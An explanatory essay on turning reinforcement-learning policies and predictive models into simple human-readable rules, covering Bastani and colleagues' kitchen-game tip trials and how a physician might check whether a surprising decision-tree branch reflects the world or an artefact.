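A tip has the form "if this condition holds, take this action", and otherwise players do what they would have done anyway. To estimate how much a tip would help, Bastani and colleagues used the lemma behind VIPER and its *Q* values (the total reward to expect after each action), with the best policy making all the later choices:

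gain from a tip ≈ the average, over recorded games, of the sum over steps *t* of [ *Q*(*sₜ*, action with the tip) − *Q*(*sₜ*, player's own action) ]

Each time step in the kitchen reduces the score by one point. Suppose that perfect play would need 22 more steps after the player's move, but only 20 if the player had followed the tip. That moment adds 2 to the tip's gain. A moment adds nothing if the tip does not apply or if the player already did what it recommends.

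Bastani and colleagues assume in their formula that players who follow the tip would still reach the same situations as before. Without this approximation, they would have had to run an experiment for every candidate tip. The assumption is questionable for advice that changes the rest of the game, although they report that the situations did not change much in practice.

To apply the formula, the researchers trained a neural network to play the game and used a random forest to estimate the *Q* values. They had recorded games from 183 people who had played with the full staff and 172 who had also played without the chef, and used only the slowest quarter of each group. They discarded tips that rarely applied or that contradicted the network more than half the time. They simplified the wording by merging instructions about individual burgers into sentences such as "Server should cook twice".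 In pilot studies, players given several tips together found the advice too complicated to put into practice.

The formula chose "Chef should never plate" for the full kitchen and "Server should cook twice" for the kitchen without a chef. The second rule makes sense even though the server is the slowest cook. If the sous-chef cooks three burgers and the server one, the sous-chef spends 24 steps cooking. If they cook two each, the longest cooking time is still 24 steps, now for the server, but the sous-chef spends only 16 steps cooking and has time to chop three of the burgers and plate two.

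### Why copying the most frequent actions does worse

Bastani and colleagues compared these tips with two alternatives. The first came from the same kind of calculation, but with *Q* replaced by a count of how often the best policy takes each action in each state. A tip therefore scores well if it often matches the policy, whether or not the action makes much difference.

When the chef was absent, this method chose the tip "Sous-chef should plate twice". The tip is correct, since the best plan includes it, but it saves little time because plating comes at the end and the delays come from cooking. Fidelity is a weak guide to reward for the same reason, since a tree can match the model on decisions that have little effect on the reward.

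For the other alternative, the earlier players voted after their last round for the most useful tip from a list of 13 or 14. For the full kitchen they preferred "Strategically leave some workers idle", which is right but does not say which workers or when. Without the chef, they preferred "Server should cook once", which is wrong. It won 28% of the votes, ahead of "Server should never cook" with 24%. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri report in *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* that the best players also preferred the wrong tip.

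### How much the tips helped

New players, also from Mechanical Turk, then took part in two randomised trials. In the first, 1,317 people played three rounds with the full staff. In the second, 1,011 people played two rounds with the full staff and four without the chef. In the journal version, *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025) explain that the first trial tests whether a tip can refine people's play, and the second whether it can help them adapt when the best strategy changes. Players in these trials earned bonuses for finishing quickly, not for following a tip.

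The table gives the average number of steps in the final round.

| Tip | Full kitchen | Without the chef |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.86 | 37.82 |
| Greatest expected gain | 22.99 | 37.14 |
| Policy's most frequent action | 24.04 | 38.37 |
| Earlier players' favourite | 24.06 | 37.62 |
| Best possible time | 20 | 34 |

(The text of the 2021 paper gives 22.5 steps for the best group in the full kitchen, but its own table and the later appendix both give 22.99.)

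The tip with the greatest expected gain beat every alternative in both trials, and the differences were statistically significant. The tip based on frequent actions did not help in the full kitchen, and without the chef, players who saw it were slower than players who had no tip. It may have distracted them from the cooking.

The improvements are modest. In both trials, the best tip closed about a fifth of the gap between unaided players and the optimum. According to the appendix, the formula predicted that the tips would help an average player by 2.1 steps in the full kitchen and 1.8 without the chef. The actual differences were 0.87 and 0.68, less than half as much. This is not surprising, because the formula assumes that everyone follows the tip, and many players did not.

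The best tip had a more striking effect on how many people played perfectly. In the full kitchen, 35% of players with this tip finished the last round in the perfect 20 steps, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. Without the chef, 19% finished in the perfect 34 steps, compared with less than 1% in every other group. The rest of the players with this tip must have averaged about 37.9 steps, almost the same as the whole group without a tip. The average gain could therefore have come entirely from the fifth of players who worked out the full strategy. This tip might suit a teacher who wants a few people to make a breakthrough better than a manager who wants the whole staff to be slightly faster.

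The analysis leaves out 35% of the 2,025 people who started the first trial and almost half of the 1,965 who started the second. Some failed an attention check or did not follow the instructions, and others could not finish a round within 45 steps. If a confusing tip caused more people to fail, the players who remained in that group would make the tip look better than it was. Bastani and colleagues ran all the groups at the same time, which protects against changes in who was using the website but not against this problem.

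### A correct tip that players did not believe

Without the chef, players followed the wrong tip, "Server should cook once", more often than the right one, "Server should cook twice". They had just spent two rounds learning that the server should not cook, and the wrong tip required a smaller change. In the other trial, Bastani and colleagues asked people who had only played with the full staff to imagine that the chef had left. Their most popular advice was that the server shouldn't cook at all.

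People with no tip had the server cook once about as often as people whose tip told them to. The earlier players had recommended something that most people would do anyway, which helps explain why their tip was popular but not very useful. A tip can only help much if it changes what people do, and people are more likely to doubt such advice. Players' comments on the correct tip included "Seemed counterintuitive", and several said they ignored it until they ran into trouble.

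The proportion of players who followed the correct tip more than doubled over the four rounds. Bastani and colleagues conclude that, besides understanding an instruction, people have to believe that it will help and need time to fit it into the rest of their work.

Players given the correct tip also came to follow other parts of the best plan that they had not been shown. For example, they were more likely to have the server chop only once and the sous-chef plate twice. Bastani and colleagues take this as evidence that players combined the tip with their own experience to discover more of the strategy. That may be so, but the tip itself also makes these choices more likely, because a server who spends 24 steps cooking has little time left to chop, and the sous-chef has more time to plate.

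Distrust of machines does not appear to explain the low compliance. Players in the main trials did not know where their tip came from. In a pilot study, Bastani and colleagues told one group that an AI algorithm had chosen the tip and told the other group nothing. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed the tip or how well they played, although only 90 people completed the study.

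A larger follow-up with 1,496 players tested ways to get people to follow the correct tip from the start. In the first two rounds without the chef, one group received the maximum bonus if they had the server cook twice. A second group read a message saying that most of the best players had adopted the rule even though it might seem counterintuitive. A third received both the bonus and the message. A fourth saw "Server should cook once" for one round before the correct tip replaced it, to make the change more gradual. A fifth saw only the correct tip.

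Bastani and colleagues report the results under the heading "Improving Compliance May Not Improve Performance". A possible reason is that the tip only helps as part of a new plan. A player who has the server cook twice but changes nothing else may finish later than before. The people who followed the tip voluntarily in the main trial may have worked out that plan, in which case paying others to follow the tip without the rest of the plan would not have the same effect.

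"Server should cook twice" is four words long and easy to remember, but it is hard to see what else has to change. In the noughts-and-crosses experiments, by contrast, some correct rules did harm because they were too complicated.

### From crowd workers to experts

Researchers have good reasons to test a method on crowd workers first. In games with a known optimum, they can measure exactly how far a person's decisions fall short, which is rarely possible in medicine or business. Crowd workers are also cheap to recruit, so researchers can afford groups large enough to detect an improvement of less than one step.

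Crowd workers are beginners, and an expert has less room to improve. The closest comparison in these experiments is the decreasing version of the monkey game, where people's habits were already good. The flowchart made no clear difference there in either experiment that tried it. The kitchen formula similarly predicted that the tips would help weaker players more, saving the slowest quarter 3.6 steps in the full kitchen and 4.4 without the chef, about twice the saving predicted for players in general.

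Experts also have firmer beliefs. Two rounds with a full staff were enough to make many players reject a correct tip, and a physician who has treated patients for 20 years may be much harder to convince. But an expert may also see at once why an odd-looking rule works and what else needs to change, which most of the kitchen players never did. We can't tell from these trials which effect would be stronger.

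The players could test a tip within minutes by trying it and seeing their time, and they knew that the best players finished in 34 steps. A physician who changes how she prevents diabetes may wait years for the results, and even then she can't tell from a few patients whether the change helped. The rise in compliance over four rounds depended on quick and clear feedback, so compliance may not rise in fields without such feedback.

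More fundamentally, the researchers knew that their advice was right. When players ignored "Server should cook twice", they lost a few steps. A hospital that extracts a surprising rule from its model can't be sure the rule is right. If it turns out to be wrong, like the one about nail fungus, a physician's reluctance to follow it would protect patients. But if a trial measured success by how often physicians followed the rule, this good judgement would count as a failure.

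A trial with professionals would therefore need an outcome that matters in its own right. Bastani and colleagues describe a possible setting in hospitals, where research found that experienced physicians had learned to order laboratory tests early in a visit to avoid delays. The rule is simple to state, but it takes a long time to discover alone because many other things affect how long a visit lasts. A hospital could give an extracted rule of this kind to some of its physicians, chosen at random, and compare the length and results of their patients' visits with those of other physicians' patients. Physicians could also learn such strategies from faster colleagues, so the hospital should give another group the fastest colleagues' advice to test whether extraction adds anything. The kitchen trials made a similar comparison, but their human advice came from a vote among people who had known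 the game for less than half an hour.

In both games, the person made every decision. Someone who shares the work with a program needs a rule to predict what the program will do next. A rule chosen for its reward could predict those actions poorly, especially if it leaves out as many of the policy's actions as AI-Interpret's rules do. Trials of such teams should also measure how often people correctly predict the program's next action, particularly in situations the rule leaves out.

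## Telling a fact about the world from an artefact

The designers of the monkey and kitchen games could calculate the best play, but a physician who reads a surprising branch has no such answer to compare it with. Suppose an extracted tree gives a low risk of diabetes to patients over 50 with high cholesterol who take blood-pressure tablets. The physician is thinking of leaving these patients out of a prevention programme. Her reasoning depends on five premises:

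1. The branch is stable, so another extraction from the same model would produce it again.
2. The target model also gives real patients of this kind a low risk.
3. In the hospital's records, such patients did develop diabetes less often.
4. The same holds for patients at other hospitals and for those who arrive next year.
5. Acting on the pattern would have the effect she expects, which here means that leaving these patients out would do them little harm.

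If each premise had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%. If one of them were false, the physician's conclusion could still be right, but she would need some other reason to believe it.

Each premise can fail because of a different kind of artefact:

| Premise that fails | Source of the artefact | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The branch is stable | Chance in the extraction | A fresh sample of artificial patients leads to a question about arthritis medication instead of tablets |
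| The model behaves this way | Unreal sampled inputs | The branch describes 20-year-olds with the medical history of 80-year-olds |
| The pattern is in the records | Model error | The model generalised from a handful of patients, and the other patients' outcomes don't fit |
| The pattern holds elsewhere | The way the data were recorded | A clinic keeps its diabetes diagnoses in separate files |
| The pattern holds elsewhere | A simulator's assumptions | A policy mainly catches poles that fall to the left, because simulated poles usually do |
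| Acting on it has the expected effect | Treatment already given | Pneumonia patients with asthma die less often because they get intensive care |

Some artefacts satisfy several premises. The clinic's missing diagnoses are also missing from the hospital's records, so the physician will find the pattern there and may discover the mistake only at another hospital. The effect of treatment can appear at every hospital, because doctors everywhere treat the patients they are worried about.

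### Predicting and intervening

The last premise concerns what would happen if someone changed something, and a model trained to predict does not normally answer that question. The usual notation for the difference comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- P(*Y* | *X*) is the probability of *Y* among cases where *X* happens to be true.
- P(*Y* | do(*X*)) is the probability of *Y* if someone intervenes to make *X* true.

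Suppose patients have a 30% risk of diabetes without treatment, and treatment halves it to 15%. Of the patients who see a doctor, 80% get the treatment. For 1,000 such patients:

| | Patients | Risk | Cases of diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 800 | 15% | 120 |
| Untreated | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| All who see a doctor | 1,000 | 18% | 180 |

P(diabetes | sees a doctor) is 18%. If the hospital counts anything below 20% as low risk, a branch that labels these patients low risk predicts correctly and will pass any test on past records. But if the hospital stops treating them because of the label, the relevant figure is P(diabetes | sees a doctor, do(no treatment)), which is 30%, so among 1,000 patients there will be 300 cases instead of 180.

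The same branch could be a good guide to a different decision. Suppose the hospital wants to find people who need treatment but aren't getting it, and patients who never see a doctor get no treatment. Treating 1,000 of those patients would prevent 150 cases. Among 1,000 patients who do see a doctor, only 200 are untreated, and treating them would prevent 30 cases. The hospital would be right to start with the patients whom the model labels high risk.

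If the hospital treated the patients with a predicted diabetes risk of 30%, and the treatment meant that only 15% of them developed diabetes, the model would begin to look wrong. Once people act on a model's predictions, comparing those predictions with outcomes is misleading unless the records also show who received treatment.

Even then, comparing treated with untreated patients may not reveal what the treatment does, because doctors tend to treat the patients most at risk. Suppose half of 1,000 patients have a 40% risk without treatment and the other half have a 10% risk. Treatment halves both risks, and doctors treat 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. The 500 treated patients then have 85 cases (17%) and the 500 untreated patients have 80 (16%), so the treatment appears useless.

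If the records show which group *z* each patient belongs to, and nothing else affects both treatment and diabetes, a researcher can correct for this:

P(*Y* | do(*treatment*)) = the sum, over groups *z*, of P(*Y* | *treatment*, *z*) × P(*z*)

This gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5% with treatment, and 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25% without it.

### A survey question that invites the mistake

Bastani and colleagues gave graduate students a question that makes it easy to confuse prediction with intervention. They told the students that smoking increases the risk of diabetes, then asked which patients a stop-smoking programme should target, "according to the decision tree".

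The first statement is about causes in the world, so a reader will naturally take the answer as a fact about causes too. But the tree can only show for which patients the predicted risk depends on smoking. Bastani and colleagues checked the answers against the forest with a formula that contains Pearl's notation:

E[ *f*(*x*) | *C*, do(*non-smoker*) ] − E[ *f*(*x*) | *C* ]

Here *C* describes a group of smokers, *f* is the forest, and E is an average over artificial patients in the group. The intervention in this formula changes an entry in a patient's record. The hospital needs to know what happens when the patient stops smoking:

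P(*diabetes* | *C*, do(*stops smoking*)) − P(*diabetes* | *C*)

The two differences may not match, for several reasons. Most of the non-smokers in the records may never have smoked, and their risk may differ from that of someone who quit last month. People who quit often gain weight, but the formula changes only the smoking entry. And if doctors record smoking mainly for patients they see often, the entry may partly indicate contact with a doctor, much as nail fungus did.

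The question reasonably tested whether students could read the tree, but "For which patients does the tree's prediction depend on smoking?" would have tested the same skill. The original wording is closer to what a hospital manager would ask, which is a reason to expect managers to make this mistake with real trees.

### Experts who can explain anything

A physician's knowledge may not be enough to protect against artefacts, because people are good at finding reasons for things they have just been told. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reviews research on the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that one could have predicted it. The consequences it lists include fixing on one causal explanation while neglecting other reasonable ones, and general overconfidence.

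An essay on the website Read the Sequences describes an experiment in which Daphna Baratz showed college students supposed research findings. Some were true, such as the finding that people spend a larger share of their income in good times than in a recession, and others were the opposite of a true finding. Students rated both kinds as what they would have predicted.

The experiment had students judge everyday claims, so it doesn't show how often a physician would explain a false branch. Researchers could test this directly by reversing some branches of a real tree, mixing them with unaltered ones, and asking physicians to explain each. If physicians explained the reversed branches as readily as the unaltered ones, their explanations would be no evidence that a branch was true.

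False patterns can also involve the concepts an expert expects to see. *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment* examined a common method for finding groups of genes whose activity across the brain matches a map of some trait. When the researchers supplied maps made of random numbers, the method often found significant matches. In mice, genes associated with learning matched 20% of the random maps, and genes associated with the regulation of connections between brain cells matched 23%. A neuroscientist who got such a result from a real map could easily explain why a brain trait involves learning.

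The second diabetes provider's tree assigned a higher risk to younger patients with high cholesterol. Bastani and colleagues give two possible explanations, which have different implications for whom the provider should help, so an explanation's plausibility is not enough reason to act on it. An explanation becomes useful when it predicts something else that researchers can check. For example, if the reason is that doctors do more to protect older patients, those patients' files should contain more preventive advice.

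### Experts who reject what they do not expect

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), Han, Ektefaie and colleagues tested whether prior knowledge affects how people judge a model from an explanation. They showed 22 doctors and 22 computer-science students chest X-rays with either pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Each X-ray came with highlighted areas that a model had supposedly relied on, and a score from 0 to 1 for how faithfully the highlighting described the model. The areas were either medically relevant or irrelevant, and the score was either very high or very low. The researchers told participants that all the models were 97% accurate, then asked them to rate, from −2 to 2, whether they would recommend each one.

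When the faithfulness score was high, doctors rated models with relevant highlighting 1.81 points above models with irrelevant highlighting. This is sensible, since faithful highlighting that shows a model relying on irrelevant areas is a good reason to reject it. But the difference was still 1.11 points when the score was so low that the highlighting revealed almost nothing about the model. Ratings differed between high and very low scores by 0.82 points when the highlighted areas were relevant and by 0.11 when they were not, and neither difference was significant after correction for the study's 36 tests.

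The researchers taught some students to tell male from female butterflies, and these students judged butterfly models in much the same way, so this habit may not take years of training to develop. Han and colleagues also conclude that people without expertise base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is weaker because only one of the four relevant tests was significant. The models and highlighting were invented, and doctors might treat a tree differently. Still, the result suggests that printing a tree's fidelity at the bottom may not affect an expert's judgement.

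An older study, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (put online in 2018), found a similar preference for rules. A program learned rules from two medical data sets, one of them for dementia screening, with and without monotonicity constraints. Such a constraint lets a feature change the prediction in only one direction, so a worse memory score, for instance, could never lower the predicted risk of dementia. On average, experts were more willing to use the constrained rules, which were at least as accurate as the others.

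The experts' preference did not reduce accuracy there, but applying such constraints to an extracted tree would be a mistake. If the diabetes tree had not been allowed to lower its risk estimate for an extra diagnosis, the nail-fungus branch would have disappeared from the tree but remained in the forest, and the physicians would have approved a dangerous model. The constraint would also remove any true rule that contradicts current medical opinion, the kind most worth discovering. Even without constraints, people may dismiss such rules, as many kitchen players did with the correct tip about the server.

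*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) accepts that experts are prone to confirmation bias, but argues for validating explanations systematically rather than abandoning them, since other sciences have found ways to manage bias without giving up expert insight. This seems right, because it is hard to do without experts. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes image models deliberately trained to rely on irrelevant signals, such as a small tag or a blurred background. It suggests that explanations may not help users find such a signal if they don't already know about it. But it also holds that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise.

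A hospital could ask its physicians to write down what they expect the tree to show before they see it. For each surprising branch, it could ask them for at least two explanations and a way to tell them apart, instead of asking whether the branch is believable.

### What connects a model to the world?

Philosophers of science have debated how a model can teach us anything about the world when it is very simple or, like a neural network, impossible to read. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* begins with Thomas Schelling's simple model of segregation. Two types of coin on a checkerboard stand for people of two races. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type, and the process repeats until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are of the other type.

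Schelling's model showed how people's preferences about their neighbours could produce segregation without racist institutions, but not that any real city became segregated that way. Researchers tested this many years later and found limited evidence that such preferences are an actual cause. Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon. She argues that this, rather than a model's complexity, is the main obstacle to learning about the world from machine learning.

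She compares three neural networks that are about equally hard to understand:

- A network that recognises skin cancer from photographs has a strong link, because doctors already know that the appearance of a mole is related to cancer.
- Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from medical records, has a weaker one. It did poorly on diabetes without complications, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little. Sullivan infers that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
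- A third network guessed people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight one in 91% of pairs. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and the way people pose for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with such hormones.

The last example shows how weak the link can be even when predictions are accurate and experts have a theory ready to explain them.

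Páez compares small surrogate trees with toy models such as Schelling's, except that a tree's target is another model. Scientists often simplify to make a calculation possible and hope to put the details back later, but putting all the details back into a surrogate would just recreate the original unreadable model. Scientists also simplify by keeping only the true causes of something. According to Páez, a surrogate can't be said to do this, because many different surrogates may be equally accurate. He concludes that surrogates are valuable because they help people use the model and work out what it would do with different inputs.

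This is a good account of validation. Páez goes further when he suggests that patients could use the tree of Bastani and colleagues to decide how to change their habits, such as by lowering their cholesterol and smoking less. He acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that surrogates do not supply the missing causal information and are only a first step towards it. Lowering cholesterol and smoking less are good advice for other reasons, but the same tree predicts a lower risk for some patients if they have nail fungus. To know which changes would help, a patient needs medical evidence from outside the tree.

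The two accounts are compatible because they concern different connections. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, describes the machine-learning model as a highly idealised toy model of the phenomenon, which makes an extracted tree a toy model of a toy model. High fidelity connects the tree to the model, but only evidence of the kind Sullivan asks for, such as clinical trials or studies that follow patients for years, can connect the model to diabetes.

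In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) objects that Sullivan has misidentified the problem. Jensen argues that a model trained on real data already has an empirical connection to the world, but we usually don't know the causal mechanism behind the patterns it finds. This "mechanism uncertainty" describes the nail-fungus case well. In the visit counts, diabetes was more common among patients with no earlier visit than among those with one, but nobody knew whether advice prevented the disease or symptoms brought people back to the doctor. Sullivan's term, "link uncertainty", fits better when a pattern comes from a recording error or a simulator, because the pattern may then not exist in the world.

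More data of the same kind may not show which mechanism is right. McCormick (2026) argues in *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure* that when a model learns from many indirect measurements, incompatible mechanisms can produce essentially the same relationships in the data. Accurate prediction and a coherent explanation are then not enough to show that anyone has found the mechanism. A million more visit counts would not distinguish between the two explanations of the nail-fungus branch, but a record of who received advice might.

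### Checks from cheap to costly

The physician can test her five premises roughly in order of cost:

| Check | What it involves | Premise it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Re-extract | Extract 20 trees with fresh samples and count how many have the branch or a similar one | The branch is stable |
| Query the model | Run the model on real patients who reach the branch, then change only the tablets entry and run it again | The model behaves this way |
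| Test in raw data | Compare the outcomes of patients whose records played no part in training or extraction | The pattern is in the records |
| Retrain | Train new models on different samples of the records and see whether they also learn the pattern | The pattern is in the records and is not an accident of one model |
| Use a second site | Repeat the comparison at another hospital | The pattern holds elsewhere |
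| Run an experiment | Assign the action at random and compare outcomes | Acting on the pattern has the expected effect |

The first two checks need only computer time. They show what the model does, so someone validating the model can usually stop there. If the branch fails them, the model provides no reason to believe the pattern, and there is little point in doing the remaining checks.

The physician needs about 200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between risks of 18% and 30% in raw data, at the usual 5% significance level. Bastani and colleagues had 174 test patients altogether. She also has to allow for the number of branches she tests. A tree with 31 nodes has 15 questions, and if she tested 15 independent false patterns, one from each question, there would be a 54% chance that at least one passed by luck.

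Retraining the model helps identify patterns that arose by chance, but not those caused by faults in the records. Ten models trained on one hospital's records will all learn the same mistake if diagnoses are missing from those records, so their agreement is not evidence that the pattern is real.

A second site is most informative if it differs from the first in the way that might have produced the artefact. If the physician suspects the clinic's filing system, she should look for a hospital that keeps all its diagnoses together. If she suspects treatment, she needs a hospital where doctors treat these patients differently, since one where they treat them the same way would show the same misleading pattern. For a policy trained in a simulator, the equivalent is to change the simulator's assumptions, for example by starting the pole on the other side or by giving the bridge program only the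 cards a real player can see.

An experiment should test the decision the hospital is considering, but it would be wrong to withdraw a useful treatment from half the patients. In the worked example, the hospital could instead find untreated patients in the low-risk branch and offer treatment to a random half of them. If 80% accept, that half will have an 18% risk, compared with 30% for the others, so the trial again needs about 200 patients in each group. A clear difference would show that the branch's low risk depends on treatment. The main drawback is that diabetes may take years to develop, but in the kitchen game, researchers could test a rule drawn from a trained policy in a randomised trial within minutes of play.

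How many of these checks are necessary depends on what happens if the pattern is false. Sullivan argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that the risk of harmful error raises the standard of evidence for connecting a model to the world. A hospital that uses the tree only to decide which patients to call first might reasonably act after testing the pattern in its own records, since a mistake would mean calling some people a few weeks late. It should have evidence from an experiment before it stops anyone's treatment.
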